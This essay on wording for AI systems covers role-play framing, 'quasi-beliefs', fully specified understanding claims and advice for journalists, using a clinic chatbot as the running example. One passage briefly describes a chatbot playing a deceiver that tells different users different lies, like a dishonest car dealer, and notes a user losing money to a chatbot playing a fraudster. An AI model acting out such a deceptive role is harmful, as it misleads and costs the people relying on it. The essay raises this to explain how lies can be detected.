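Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and Imperial College London, wants to keep the mental words but apply them to a character that the chatbot plays. Writers would say that the character knows things, wants things and makes mistakes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose this in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* because they think that taking words like "knows" literally exaggerates how much the machine resembles a person, but that more exact substitutes often produce prose that is "clumsy and hard to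 follow".

They illustrate this with a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022. When asked who the champions are, it answers France, who won in 2018. On their account, the chatbot is playing a helpful, truthful person from before the 2022 final, who would believe this answer, but the chatbot doesn't literally believe it.

The idea lets them separate three kinds of false statement without deciding whether the machine has beliefs:

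- A chatbot that is making something up will give very different answers if the user has it answer the same question many times.
- One that is playing an honest but misinformed character will keep giving much the same answer.
- One that is playing a deceiver may also be consistent, but it has to tell different people different things.

One example of deception is a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so an investigator who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the lies. "The chatbot lied" and "the chatbot made a mistake" therefore lead to different tests, even if neither is literally true.

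Shanahan and colleagues also warn against picturing an actor who has studied a part. If someone asks a chatbot to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it may not choose one. It only has to keep its answers consistent. If the player gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time. A chatbot that writes hidden notes before it replies could record its choice there, so this example fits some systems better than others.

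In the clinic example, the proposal gives "The chatbot played an assistant who understood the patient's question." A reader might take this to mean that the reply is worthless, since an actor can play a brilliant surgeon without knowing any surgery. But some parts require the skill itself. An actor can look like a chess champion by following a script, but to win real games he has to play well. To reply to the point when a patient asks something new, the chatbot must somehow work out what she is asking. Describing the chatbot as playing a role therefore makes it easier to deny that it feels concern than to deny that it can do the job.

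Shanahan and colleagues also take a side on consciousness by asserting that there is "no-one at home". They focus on models before the further training that turns them into commercial chatbots, and say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after that training. They add that a role-played act can do real harm, since a user who sends money to a chatbot playing a fraudster still loses the money.

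On his web page *Large Language Models*, Shanahan treats role play as a temporary measure. He thinks that adding capacities that today's models lack could gradually make it legitimate to say, more literally, that a model believes something. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a commentary on a manifesto by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, expresses doubt that encouraging users to see models as playing roles would do much to stop them from attributing consciousness to chatbots, though it might help a little if companies did it well.

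### Marking the word

A mental word misleads most when a writer can use it in two senses at once. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call this strategic polysemy in a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026). Terms such as "hallucination" and "introspection" have narrow technical definitions but keep their everyday associations. A company can impress customers with the everyday sense, then claim it meant the technical one when somebody objects. Marking the word would show which sense the writer means.

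The Australian philosopher David Chalmers has proposed such a mark. He wants to keep mental words because we explain people mainly by what they believe and want. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) expects explanations of this kind to be central for AI too. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes chatbots as having *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of a system with the corresponding belief. This is close to Daniel Dennett's theory of belief, except that Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a belief.

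The prefix "quasi-" saves time in practical discussions. A programmer may want to know whether a chatbot assumes her computer runs Linux or Windows, because that affects the code it writes. She can ask what it quasi-believes without starting an argument about minds.

But a reader learns very little from the prefix. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes Chalmers's own remark that quasi-beliefs are "cheap" and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. The author objects that even ELIZA could have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a table, would have as many quasi-beliefs as a person who gave the same replies. So "quasi-understood" applies to both models in Queloz and Beckmann's example, the one that tracks the disease and the one that repeats familiar phrases, even though the doctor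 needed to tell them apart.

The same essay objects that a user can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs by telling it to play a villain. Chalmers thinks chatbots are consistent enough for the term to be useful, even if it fails in some areas. He is probably right about simple facts, such as Paris being in France, but less so about opinions, which may change with the wording of the request. A writer could answer the objection by saying when the quasi-belief holds, for example "in ordinary conversation".

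Chalmers uses the prefix "quasi-" to avoid saying whether the belief is real, but many readers will take it to mean that the belief is fake.

### Stating the whole claim

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) keep the word "understand" but ask writers to specify which system understands what, and in what sense. They treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so "Does AI understand language?" is not a definite question until both are specified.

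In their main example, two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP has a table of actual measurements. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets only 76 per cent of the test questions right, while LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent.

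Two imaginary scientists accept these results but disagree about which program understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark chooses LOOK-UP because it has the higher score. Dr Decode chooses EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance, and he regards the score as only indirect evidence of understanding. Chen and colleagues call Dr Benchmark's account ability-based and Dr Decode's model-based.

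Specifying the target, T, removes part of the dispute. Suppose LOOK-UP has entries only for whole seconds. It can't give a distance for a fall of 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives ½ × 9.8 × 2.5² = 30.6 metres. Dr Benchmark has a case for LOOK-UP if T is "falls through air lasting a whole number of seconds", but even he should prefer EQUATION if T is "falling objects in general", because its ability covers more of that target.

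Some people think understanding requires more than the right abilities or the right inner model. One possible requirement is the right history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from their conversations. Conversations with a different but very similar Alex would have left it in the same inner state. If we say it understands only the Alex it has talked to, we are treating its history as part of what understanding requires. Another possible requirement is experience. Someone might hold, for example, that nobody fully understands grief without having felt it.

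The system also needs specifying, because S can be a general type of model, one trained model, a trained model with web access, or a model and a person working together. A chatbot may handle the patient's question well with a drug database and badly without one. Chen and colleagues admit that the system can be hard for outsiders to specify, since many products send each message to one of several models.

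Their procedure is to name the system and the target, choose the sense of "understand", check that the evidence fits that sense and is broad enough for the claim, and only then make the claim. They deliberately do not decide which sense is correct. Four scientists could follow every step and still disagree about whether a system understands anxiety, because one looks at its inner states, another at its performance, another at its history and the last at whether it feels anything. The scientists would at least know why they disagreed, but a regulator deciding whether the system may treat patients would still have to choose among their answers.

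### One sentence, six versions

The table applies each proposal to the clinic's chatbot. The inferences are guesses about what a reasonable reader would conclude.

| Wording | The sentence | Reliability | Consciousness | Responsibility | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The chatbot understood the patient's question. | It will probably handle similar questions | It may have been aware of her | Only the chatbot appears | 6 |
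| Meaningless label | The chatbot ran process G0034 on the patient's question. | No inference | No inference | Only the chatbot appears | 9 |
| Use and users | The patient used the clinic's chatbot to look up a drug risk, and the output was relevant. | This reply was relevant | Probably none | The clinic provides the chatbot | 17 |
| Role | The chatbot played an assistant who understood the patient's question. | Unclear, since actors often lack a character's skills | Probably none | Only the chatbot appears | 10 |
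| Marked word | The chatbot quasi-understood the patient's question. | It behaved as if it understood | Open, though "quasi" may sound like "not" | Only the chatbot appears | 6 |
| Full claim | The clinic's chatbot, in its March version and without web access, understands questions about common drug combinations, in the sense that it replied to the point in 188 of 200 tests. | About 94 per cent on such questions | Open | The clinic provides the chatbot | 31 |

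Confusion about who is responsible is the easiest to fix. Changing "the chatbot" to "the clinic's chatbot" adds one word and works under any of the proposals, including the ones that keep "understood". To show how reliable the chatbot is, a writer has to give a number or a comparison, because no verb can supply either.

The full claim is also the only version that shows what the clinic measured. A reply can be to the point and still be wrong, and some of the 188 replies may have contained bad advice about drugs. "Understood the question" doesn't mean the answer was correct either, but a hurried reader may well assume it was.

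No author could write out the 31-word claim every time, but an author could state it in full once and write "understands" after that, as Charles Babbage did with "the engine knows". A headline, however, can circulate without the article that explains what the word means.

### What a journalist can do

Bender and Inie address journalists. They accept that technical descriptions mean little to most readers, but think finding clear and accurate wording is still part of a journalist's job. Their main advice is to ask who is using the model and what for.

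Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* also suggests that reporters describe what the company did. They can write that it "configured, tested, and deployed a model with known limitations" instead of writing that a system "decided". The article connects this suggestion with official guidance that was not written for newsrooms. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, emphasise transparency and accountability, and the US standards agency NIST stresses describing a system's abilities and limits accurately.

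A reporter could combine this advice in one sentence: "The clinic's chatbot gave a relevant reply, as it had in 188 of 200 tests by the clinic." This includes the test result and who ran the tests, so readers can judge the result for themselves. But it doesn't explain how the chatbot arrived at the reply, so it is less useful for predicting how the chatbot would respond to an unusual patient. If a company has published no test results, the reporter can say so, which helps readers more than replacing "understood" with "processed".

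### No direct test so far

No experiment seems to have shown whether any of these wordings helps readers judge a system better. Inie and colleagues' experiment on trust comes closest, but people who trust a machine less are not necessarily judging it more accurately. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* cites that experiment among works that link human-like perceptions to misplaced trust, although the human-like descriptions made almost no difference to participants' choices overall.

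Bender and Inie hope that better wording will improve people's knowledge of AI. They cite a 2025 article which found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it and more likely to see it as magical. That finding is a reason to want a better-informed public, but it doesn't show that replacing "answer" with "output" would inform anyone.

Researchers could test this directly by giving every reader the same facts about a chatbot but varying the wording. If the facts varied too, the longest description might do best just because it contained more information. Readers would estimate the chance that the chatbot will reply to the point to each of several new questions, and the researchers would then put those questions to the chatbot. A standard score for each estimate is (p − r)², where p is the reader's estimate and r is 1 if the chatbot replies to the point and 0 if it doesn't.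 If it doesn't, a reader who gave it a 90 per cent chance scores 0.81 and one who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.36. The wording with the lowest average score would mislead people least about the chatbot's reliability.

The method won't work for consciousness, because there is no agreed answer to score readers against. Researchers could still ask readers what they think the writer claimed. If many readers took "quasi-understood" to mean that the chatbot certainly has no mind, that would count against the term, even if they were right about the chatbot.
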